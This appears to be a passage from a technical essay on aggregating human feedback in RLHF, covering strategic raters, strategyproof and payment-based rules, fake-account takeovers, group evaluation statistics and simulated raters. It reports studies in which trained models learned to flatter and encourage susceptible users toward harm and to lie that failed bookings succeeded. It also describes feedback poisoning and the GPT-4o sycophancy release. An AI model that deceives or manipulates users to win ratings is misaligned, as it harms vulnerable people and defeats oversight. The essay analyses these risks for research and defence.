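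*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* is more reassuring, though it covers a different setting. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if raters can misreport which option they prefer, but not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule known as voting by issues. Raters can still manipulate the outcome by varying how consistently they choose, but their scope to do so shrinks fast as they become more decisive. The result depends on the paper's model, since the two raters who demoted $a$ also changed only the direction of their choices. But it implies that letting people report how strongly they prefer an option is riskier than letting them report which one they prefer, even though developers need to know the strength of preferences to notice when a few people have a lot at stake.

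### The price of honesty

One response is to accept only strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with $k$ raters, no such rule can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. If a rule can produce more than two outcomes and no voter can ever gain by lying, one fixed voter must always get their favourite. Allowing lotteries adds little, because a lottery in which no voter can gain by lying can only mix such dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them. They all share a second choice worth almost 1, and every other answer is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has an average utility of nearly 1, while any dictator's favourite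 averages about 0.01.

Real raters are rarely spread out like this, so the theorem doesn't mean that honesty always loses 99 percent of utility. But it does show that any method that does better must rely on some assumption about the raters or the answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues make such assumptions and propose a method based on the median. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, the honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average, but the median stays at 6.

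The method, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works in four steps:

1. For each rater, estimate how much weight they give to every feature of an answer.
2. Work out the range of weights that fit the rater's comparisons reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing for those ranges.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians.

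A rater who likes warmth can't raise the median further by claiming to love it, and claiming to dislike it could only lower the median. This reasoning assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy can adjust every feature independently, so that an answer could always become warmer without becoming less detailed. If both assumptions hold and the raters' weights are known exactly, the method is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by lying. With limited data it is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can change which rater is the median. The possible gain from lying scales with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per rater. It also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the assistant might do, not just what the best policy would do.

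Leaving out logarithms and the effect of coverage, average utility falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The second term grows with the number of raters. With ten features and 100 raters, reducing it to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each rater, but the median person in the Community Alignment dataset made 67. The formula is an upper limit, so the method may need far less data in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for datasets of the usual size.

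The first term relies on the median getting closer to the average as more raters join, which happens only if preferences are roughly symmetric. In the college example, grant information has a positive average effect, but the median student loses 1 point however many students take part. The median limits the influence of a few people with extreme claims because it doesn't depend on how extreme those claims are. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how much the low-income students gain.

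### Charging raters for their influence

Another way to keep raters honest is to make them pay for the harm their reports do to others. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example of what goes wrong without payments. Raters divide 100 percent between two answers. One rater honestly says 60–40, and everyone else says 20–80. A rule based on the minimum takes the lowest figure for each answer, here 20 and 40, and rescales them to 33–67. If the first rater instead reports about 87–13, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, and the result is the 60–40 split that rater wanted, however many other raters there are.

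Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. If $d(P_j, p)$ is the distance between rater $j$'s report and a result $p$, and $p^*$ is the result that minimises the total distance for all raters, then rater $i$ pays

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p^*) - \min_p \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p).$$

The charge is how much worse off the others are because rater $i$ took part. In the earlier example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6, suppose distance is measured by the square of the difference. If the first rater honestly reports 3, the result is 5, which is 1 point from each of the other ratings, so the rater pays 1 + 1 = 2. If the rater reports 0 instead, the result is 4, which is 2 points from each of the others, and the charge is 4 + 4 = 8. The lie moves the result from 2 points to 1 point away from the rater's true rating, which reduces the squared distance by 3 but raises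 the charge by 6.

Under this scheme, each rater does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. But it would be hard to put into practice, because companies pay raters, and few people would pay to give a chatbot a thumbs-down. Park, Liu and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that a company could build them into raters' pay. Even then, the charges must be in units that matter equally to everyone. Otherwise, a wealthy lobby might willingly pay for influence, while a poor user with an honest but unusual opinion might be unable to afford to report it. The proof also doesn't cover groups that coordinate their reports.

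### Giving each opinion its share

A lottery over answers can limit the damage without making lying pointless. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, train a policy to give each answer with a probability close to the share of raters who like it best. Comparisons don't reveal those shares exactly, but they set an upper limit. If 60 percent of raters prefer some other answer to $b$, at most 40 percent can have $b$ as their favourite. For each answer $i$, let $u_i$ be the smallest share it wins against any other answer. The policy is then

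$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example with five raters, $u$ is 0.6 for $a$, 0.4 for $b$ and 0 for $c$, so the assistant gives $a$ 60 percent of the time and $b$ 40 percent. If the two supporters of $b$ pretend to like $a$ least, these figures don't change. In the takeover example, 1 percent of raters would get answer D 1 percent of the time, no matter how low they rated A.

In general, a group that makes up a share $w$ of raters can't raise the probability of its favourite above $(1+w)/2$. This limit is weak for small groups, since it would let 1 percent of raters reach 50.5 percent. A tighter bound is $u/(u+1-w)$, where $u$ is the favourite's upper limit before the manipulation. Under this bound, a small group can gain a lot only if many other people also like its favourite fairly well. If nobody else does, $u$ equals $w$ and the group gets no more than its share.

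Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. By lying, a group could increase the probability of its favourite by an average of 0.061 with RLHF, 0.012 with Nash learning and 0.0009 with a version of their method that leans slightly towards popular answers. But the purely proportional policy beat a randomly chosen film only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. Some loss is unavoidable, because no rule can be proportional in this sense and also always choose an answer that beats every other.

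A proportional policy also gives every user some answers they would reject. Anyone who asks the question in the takeover example has a 1 percent chance of getting D, and over enough conversations nearly everyone will see it. That is tolerable if D is an odd joke but not if it is a dangerous instruction. The method seems suitable for matters of taste and opinion where no answer does serious harm.

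### False accounts and invented groups

Limits based on a group's share work only if the share is accurate. A developer who collects thumbs-up clicks from anyone with an account may be counting one person many times. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that feedback from a single ordinary user on a few hundred interactions could lastingly change what a model told everyone, with almost no effect on its general benchmark score. That feedback made up a tenth of the training data in one of the main tests, far more than one user would normally supply, so the result doesn't show that a large company's assistant would be as easy to alter.

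A public rating system gives some idea of how many false raters a deployed rule can tolerate. The social network X uses an algorithm called Community Notes to decide which user-written notes to attach to posts. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which dishonest raters could suppress helpful notes once they made up 5 to 19 percent of all raters, depending on how polarised and biased the honest raters were. When the honest raters were neither polarised nor biased, about 20 percent was enough to break the system. The threshold is therefore lowest when honest people disagree strongly, which is also when a developer has most reason to care how it combines their views.

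Worst-group training can be easier to capture than rules that give larger groups more influence, because a group's size doesn't affect its priority. With MaxMin-RLHF, people who coordinate their choices don't even have to claim to belong to a particular group. If their accounts form a cluster, and that cluster's reward model gives the current assistant the lowest score, the next round of training optimizes only for their preferences.

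Verifying group membership would stop outsiders from posing as, say, deaf users, but it wouldn't stop real members from exaggerating. It can't work for clusters, because people's choices alone determine who belongs to them. It also excludes anyone who can't document their membership or would be in danger if they did. Checking only that each account belongs to a different person is less intrusive, and it is enough to ensure that the number of raters reflects the number of people.

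With a minimum group size, a takeover requires more dishonest raters. Suppose the developer uses CVaR over the worst-served 10 percent instead of the minimum. In the takeover example, the worst tenth for answer A consists of the 1 percent who report 0.1 and another 9 percent at 8, for an average of 7.21. D scores 1. To reverse the result, about 8.9 percent of all raters would have to be dishonest. But if 1 percent of users really were in danger from answer A, the rule would give them almost no protection, and the developer would have to protect them another way, such as with a fixed safety rule.

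Capping a group's weight has a similar effect and seems to harm real minorities less. If Ramesh and colleagues' mixture of the average and the worst group is applied to utilities, D wins only when the worst group's share $\chi$ is above 0.88. With $\chi$ at 0.5, D loses and assistant B wins the earlier comparison. Both results are sensible, and no pure worst-group rule gives both.

The Atkinson family needs a minimum score as well as a moderate ε. If the minimum is 0.5, so that the 1 percent can't report less for answer A, answer D wins only when ε is above about 7.6. If the minimum is 1, D can't win at any finite ε. A minimum treats everyone below it as equally badly served, so it should be set at a level where an answer is already useless or harmful. When feedback comes as comparisons, the equivalent is to limit each person's total influence by capping both the number of their comparisons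 and the strength of the preferences fitted to them.

Trimming, which discards the most unusual reports, is the most dangerous defence for real minorities. Removing the 1 percent of raters with the lowest scores for answer A would defeat the takeover, but it would also exclude a sincere minority of the same size. Larger groups lose less. If all the discarded raters came from a 20 percent minority, that minority would still make up about 19 percent of the remaining raters. The same trade-off arose with DORO, which drops the highest losses in each batch.

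Some methods go further and reverse the votes of a rater who consistently disagrees with everyone else. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns which raters to believe, which to ignore and which to reverse. According to the paper, reversing is appropriate only when all raters share an underlying goal, because otherwise the system could override a minority's valid preferences. If raters disagree about values, reversing a dissenter's vote would count it as support for what they oppose, which is worse than ignoring it.

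### Users who are misled but pleased

These defences only address dishonest reports, but people can also be sincerely wrong. Suppose 98 percent of users have a utility of 8 and the other 2 percent are easy to influence. Honest advice is worth 5 to those 2 percent, and they rate it 5. If the assistant instead flatters them and encourages a harmful plan, they rate the response 9, although it is worth 1 to them.

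| | Mean | ε = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 7.94 | 7.93 | 5 |
| Flattery, by users' ratings | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8 |
| Flattery, by true utility | 7.86 | 7.67 | 1 |

Every rule scores flattery higher than honest advice when it is applied to users' ratings, but would score it lower if applied to their true utility. Changing ε can't fix this, because no rule in the family gives a lower score when a rating rises. Other formulas that use only ratings wouldn't help either, because they must give good service and successful flattery the same score if both produce the same ratings.

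Flattery can raise the worst-group objective the most here, by 3 points compared with 0.08 for the mean, because that objective directs all the training at the people with the lowest ratings. If those people are lonely or in crisis, they may also be among the easiest to win over. Once their ratings have risen to 9, they look like the best-served users, so any rule that gives priority to the worse off will prioritize other users instead.

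*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that models can learn this strategy through training. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their description and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, users couldn't see that a booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded.

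Standard tests missed most of this. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to fix the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

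More capable models are not reliably safer. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the simulated users susceptible. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in general advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

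The researchers traced the difference between therapy and general advice to two features. Telling the larger models they were therapists made them more cautious. Larger models were also better at detecting susceptibility, such as a wish for validation, when it showed only in a user's writing style. Of seven safety benchmarks, only sycophancy predicted exploitation well, and only for general advice. The models' answers before training didn't reveal which models would go wrong.

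Both papers simulated their users, but experiments with people confirm that users can find an AI helpful even when it steers them toward harmful choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI adviser. In emotional dilemmas, participants shifted to a harmful option in 42 percent of decisions after talking to an adviser with a hidden aim, compared with 13 percent after talking to a neutral one. Yet 86 percent of participants found the manipulative adviser helpful, compared with 87 percent for the neutral one. The gap was larger in financial decisions, at 87 percent compared with 98 percent, but a developer who saw an 87 percent approval rate would probably not guess that the adviser was working against its users.

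An adviser can have this effect without a hidden aim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. As the title indicates, those answers also made them less inclined to act considerately towards others, so some of the harm fell on people who gave no ratings.

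Data from ordinary use point the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably penalise them. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and acknowledge that some users may really want to defer to the assistant. But some users later expressed regret, in words such as "it wasn't me", about sending messages the assistant had written.

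The failed ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how this can get past a company's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of its GPT-4o model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user metrics look good.

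That policy moves in the right direction by letting human judgement overrule satisfaction scores, but it depends on testers noticing the problem, and they could easily miss harm that reaches only 2 percent of users. Developers can also make targeting harder. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the hired raters who will judge it, so it can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that most raters share. Personalised assistants store information about their users, and Group Robust Preference Optimization adds the user's group to the prompt. Both give the model the information it would need to treat susceptible people differently, so training on users' own ratings is risky without other evidence of how those users fare.

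## Checking the trained assistant

The ratings used in training can't show whether an assistant serves people well, because training has already pushed it towards whatever raises those ratings. A developer needs new ratings, preferably from new people, and some evidence that doesn't depend on approval, such as whether users completed their tasks.

### What to report

| Measure | What it adds | What it misses |
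|---|---|---|
| Average utility of each group | Who gains and who loses | Badly served people inside a group, and groups nobody defined |
| Average of the lowest tenth of raters | Badly served people in any group | Who they are, and minorities much smaller than a tenth |
| Equally distributed equivalent and Atkinson index, at a stated ε | Average and inequality combined | Anything that depends on a different ε or zero point |
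| Average given up for each point the worst-off group gains | The price of protection | Who pays it |
| Results for raters and groups absent from training | Whether the gains carry over | Harm that raters don't notice |

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how large each group is, how uncertain its result is and how people were sampled. The developer should also state how it averages. An average over all ratings mostly reflects the largest groups, while an average over groups gives a group of 50 people as much influence as a group of 50,000.

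Fairness indices need the most caution, because they measure only how similar the groups' scores are and can improve when everybody is worse off. Srewa and colleagues use the index $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. In one of their ranking tests, training on the minimum gave an index of 0.99 and a worst-country score of 0.28. Adaptive weights gave a lower index (0.97) but a higher worst-country score (0.31). The Atkinson index has the same weakness, so a developer should always report the equally distributed equivalent beside it.

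The trade-off ratio is the fall in average utility divided by the worst-off group's gain. Moving from assistant A to assistant B lowered average utility by 0.2 points for each point the minority gained, and moving from B to C lowered it by 2.8. The ratio is unreliable when the gain is small. If the measured gain is 0.1 but the true gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of ten.

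Checking the assistant with new raters from groups included in training tests whether it has learned what a group wants or only what particular raters wanted. Leaving a whole group out of training tests how the assistant treats people its developers didn't plan for. Wu and Bodhwani add that good results across age groups and across genders don't guarantee good results for combinations of the two.

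### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose ten groups compare a new assistant with the old one, and the new one's true win rate is 60 percent in every group. With 100 comparisons per group, each measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 52.5 percent and the highest about 67.5 percent. A developer could easily mistake this spread for evidence that the assistant neglects one group and favours another.

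Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals don't prevent this mistake. Each interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one of the ten misses is about 40 percent. The same problem makes the average of the lowest tenth of raters too low, because each person gives only a few ratings.

Measures of the gap between groups are also too high on average, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved for several common ones. For the variance between groups, the expected result is

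$$\text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

In the example this is 0 + 24, so the groups appear to differ by a standard deviation of 4.9 points. A developer can subtract the second term, which is noise. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds the same noise again, so Lum and colleagues subtract it twice. On a standard income dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

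There are four practical remedies:

- **Split the sample.** Use half the comparisons to find the lowest group and the other half to measure it. In the example, the chosen group would show about 49 percent on the first half but, on average, 60 percent on the second.
- **Shrink the estimates.** Use partial pooling to pull noisy results towards the overall average.
- **Use simultaneous intervals.** To have about a 95 percent chance that all ten intervals are right, widen each from ±9.6 points to ±13.8.
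- **Set a minimum group size.** Keeping the simultaneous intervals within ±5 points takes about 760 comparisons per group.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, describe the standard formula for shrinkage. The group's own result gets the weight

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates and $d$ is the squared standard error of the group's result. If the true rates typically differ by 3 points, $\gamma$ is 0.27 with 100 comparisons, and a measured 52.5 percent becomes 58. With 1,000 comparisons, $\gamma$ is 0.79 and the same measurement becomes 54.

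*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) tested shrinkage on a simulated clinical trial in which the drug failed in one subgroup. Without shrinkage, 95 percent intervals for the worst-looking subgroup contained its true effect only 81 percent of the time. One form of shrinkage raised this to 91 percent and identified the failing subgroup in 63 percent of runs, up from 51 percent without shrinkage, but it also made the drug look slightly effective in that subgroup.

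Excluding subgroups below a minimum size, as software such as *meval* (2025) allows, has a similar drawback. Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people who are already overlooked. It would be better to list these subgroups as unmeasured and collect more ratings from their members.

None of these remedies corrects a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues sampled responses from PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations, choosing responses that users had rejected about twice as often as they chose the others. When they analysed the sample as if it were random, their estimates of satisfaction were biased, and collecting more labels didn't help. A developer who mostly reviews conversations that led to complaints would have the same problem.

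### Simulated raters

Hundreds of human comparisons per group are expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the raters, as in the larger MaxMin-RLHF experiment.

Simulated raters are fairly good at ranking assistants by overall popularity. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with detailed user profiles reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings in mathematics tutoring and document writing. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare four assistants, and had GPT-4o simulate each participant. Simulated and human preferences across the four assistants had a correlation of at least 0.98.

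The simulator was much worse at predicting individuals. It picked a person's favourite assistant 40 percent of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32 percent when it held its own conversations, compared with 25 percent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time. The order in which the assistants were listed also affected the simulator far more than it affected people. When the simulator held its own conversations, it ranked the assistant listed first as best in 45 percent of trials and the one listed last as best in 7 percent.

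For a worst-group measure, errors in the differences between groups matter most. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models the demographics of real survey respondents and asked them to give the respondents' answers. No model predicted individuals better than a table of the usual answers for people with the same demographics. The models also greatly exaggerated how much identity matters. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers.

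The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. When Chen and colleagues asked which group held an attitude most strongly, the models were wrong in at least half of cases. The larger models did no better, so a developer can't assume that a newer model will fix this. Training guided by a simulated panel could therefore focus on a group that isn't the worst served. These tests used short demographic descriptions, and richer profiles or training on human answers may help. But in *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which trained a simulator on survey data, one measure of fit was 0.85 for all respondents and only 0.40 for conservatives, the smallest subgroup.

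Simulated users can also be least accurate for the people an assistant serves worst. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's success rates on customer-service tasks with real people and with simulated users. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than the people, and they often gave higher ratings.

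Having humans judge on behalf of simulated users only partly solves the problem. Ding and colleagues had 13 people rank answers without knowing which method produced them. Answers from WAPA, their method for choosing which labels to collect, had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.75 when labels were chosen at random. But the raters judged whether an answer suited a written profile, not whether they liked it themselves.

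A safer use of simulation is to have a model score every conversation, then correct the average score using human ratings of a random sample. Suppose the model's scores for a group's 5,000 conversations average 7.0, and on a random 200 of them people's ratings average 0.8 points below the model's. The corrected estimate is 6.2. This removes the model's average error for that group, but if the errors vary widely, estimating their average precisely takes many human ratings. Kawano and colleagues then apply shrinkage to the corrected estimates, which was more accurate than correction alone on a benchmark and on records of a deployed agent.

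### Signs that training is going wrong

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The worst group changes at every checkpoint | Chance, or training only for whichever group is currently lowest | Measure the same checkpoint again with new ratings |
| All groups fall together | An inaccurate reward model for the group that training favours, or too much caution | Compare each group with the starting model |
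| Reward rises but fresh human ratings don't | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, strengthen the KL penalty or collect new comparisons |
| Answers become uniformly bland | A strong risk penalty, or a compromise between groups that want different things | See whether top ratings disappear along with bottom ones |
| A small group's weight keeps climbing | Preferences that are hard to predict, bad labels, coordinated accounts or utilities near zero | Compare its loss with the lowest achievable, read its comparisons and cap its weight |

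Repeating a measurement is the easiest of these checks. If ten groups are equally well served, a second sample will put a different group last about nine times in ten. If the same group comes last again, it is more likely that the assistant really does serve that group worse.

Human ratings can rise even when an assistant has problems. In PRISM-X, people preferred the assistants that Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned on human preferences. But those assistants were more sycophantic, did more to cultivate a personal relationship with the user and wrote longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a person would choose it. Developers should therefore track length and sycophancy alongside satisfaction.

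### Reading the results for three models

Suppose a developer trains one model under each objective and gets the following invented results. Utilities run from 0 for a useless answer to 10, and raters consider answers below 5 not good enough to use. Each group average comes from 400 people's single ratings, which have a standard deviation of 2, so simultaneous intervals for the three groups are about ±0.24.

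| Measure | Mean | Prioritarian (ε = 2) | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 7.40 | 7.25 | 6.36 |
| Largest group (70%) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Middle group (20%) | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Smallest group (10%) | 3.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Lowest tenth of raters | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 2 | 7.00 | 7.17 | 6.35 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Average given up per point gained by the smallest group, compared with the model to the left | – | 0.08 | 3.0 |
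| Smallest group, raters absent from training | 3.7 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| A group absent from training | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Tasks completed correctly, smallest group | 48% | 66% | 63% |

Before seeing the results, the developer decided that every group should average at least 5, and that it would give up at most half a point of average utility for each point the worst-off group gained.

The mean-trained model has the highest average score, but it beats the prioritarian model by only 0.15. Its score from the smallest group is 3.8, which is not good enough and can't be explained by sampling error, so we rule it out. That group scores the worst-group model 0.3 points higher than the prioritarian model, but the margin of error on this difference is 0.34, so the gain may not be real. The lowest tenth of raters fare almost equally under these two models.

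The prioritarian model has the highest equally distributed equivalent, and would at any ε from about 1.1 to 20. At a lower ε, the mean-trained model would rank first on this measure. Choosing by the Atkinson index alone would favor the worst-group model, which is the most equal mainly because it serves the largest group much worse. That model's price of 3.0 is six times the developer's limit, while the prioritarian model's 0.08 is well within it.

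With new raters, the worst-group model's score for the smallest group drops from 5.9 to 4.9, probably because it learned the tastes of that group's few training raters too closely. The prioritarian model's score drops only to 5.4, and it also does best for the group absent from training. The task results agree with these ratings, so the model's higher ratings probably reflect more than flattery. The developer should release the prioritarian model, even though 70 percent of users lose half a point each, because the smallest group gains 1.8 points.
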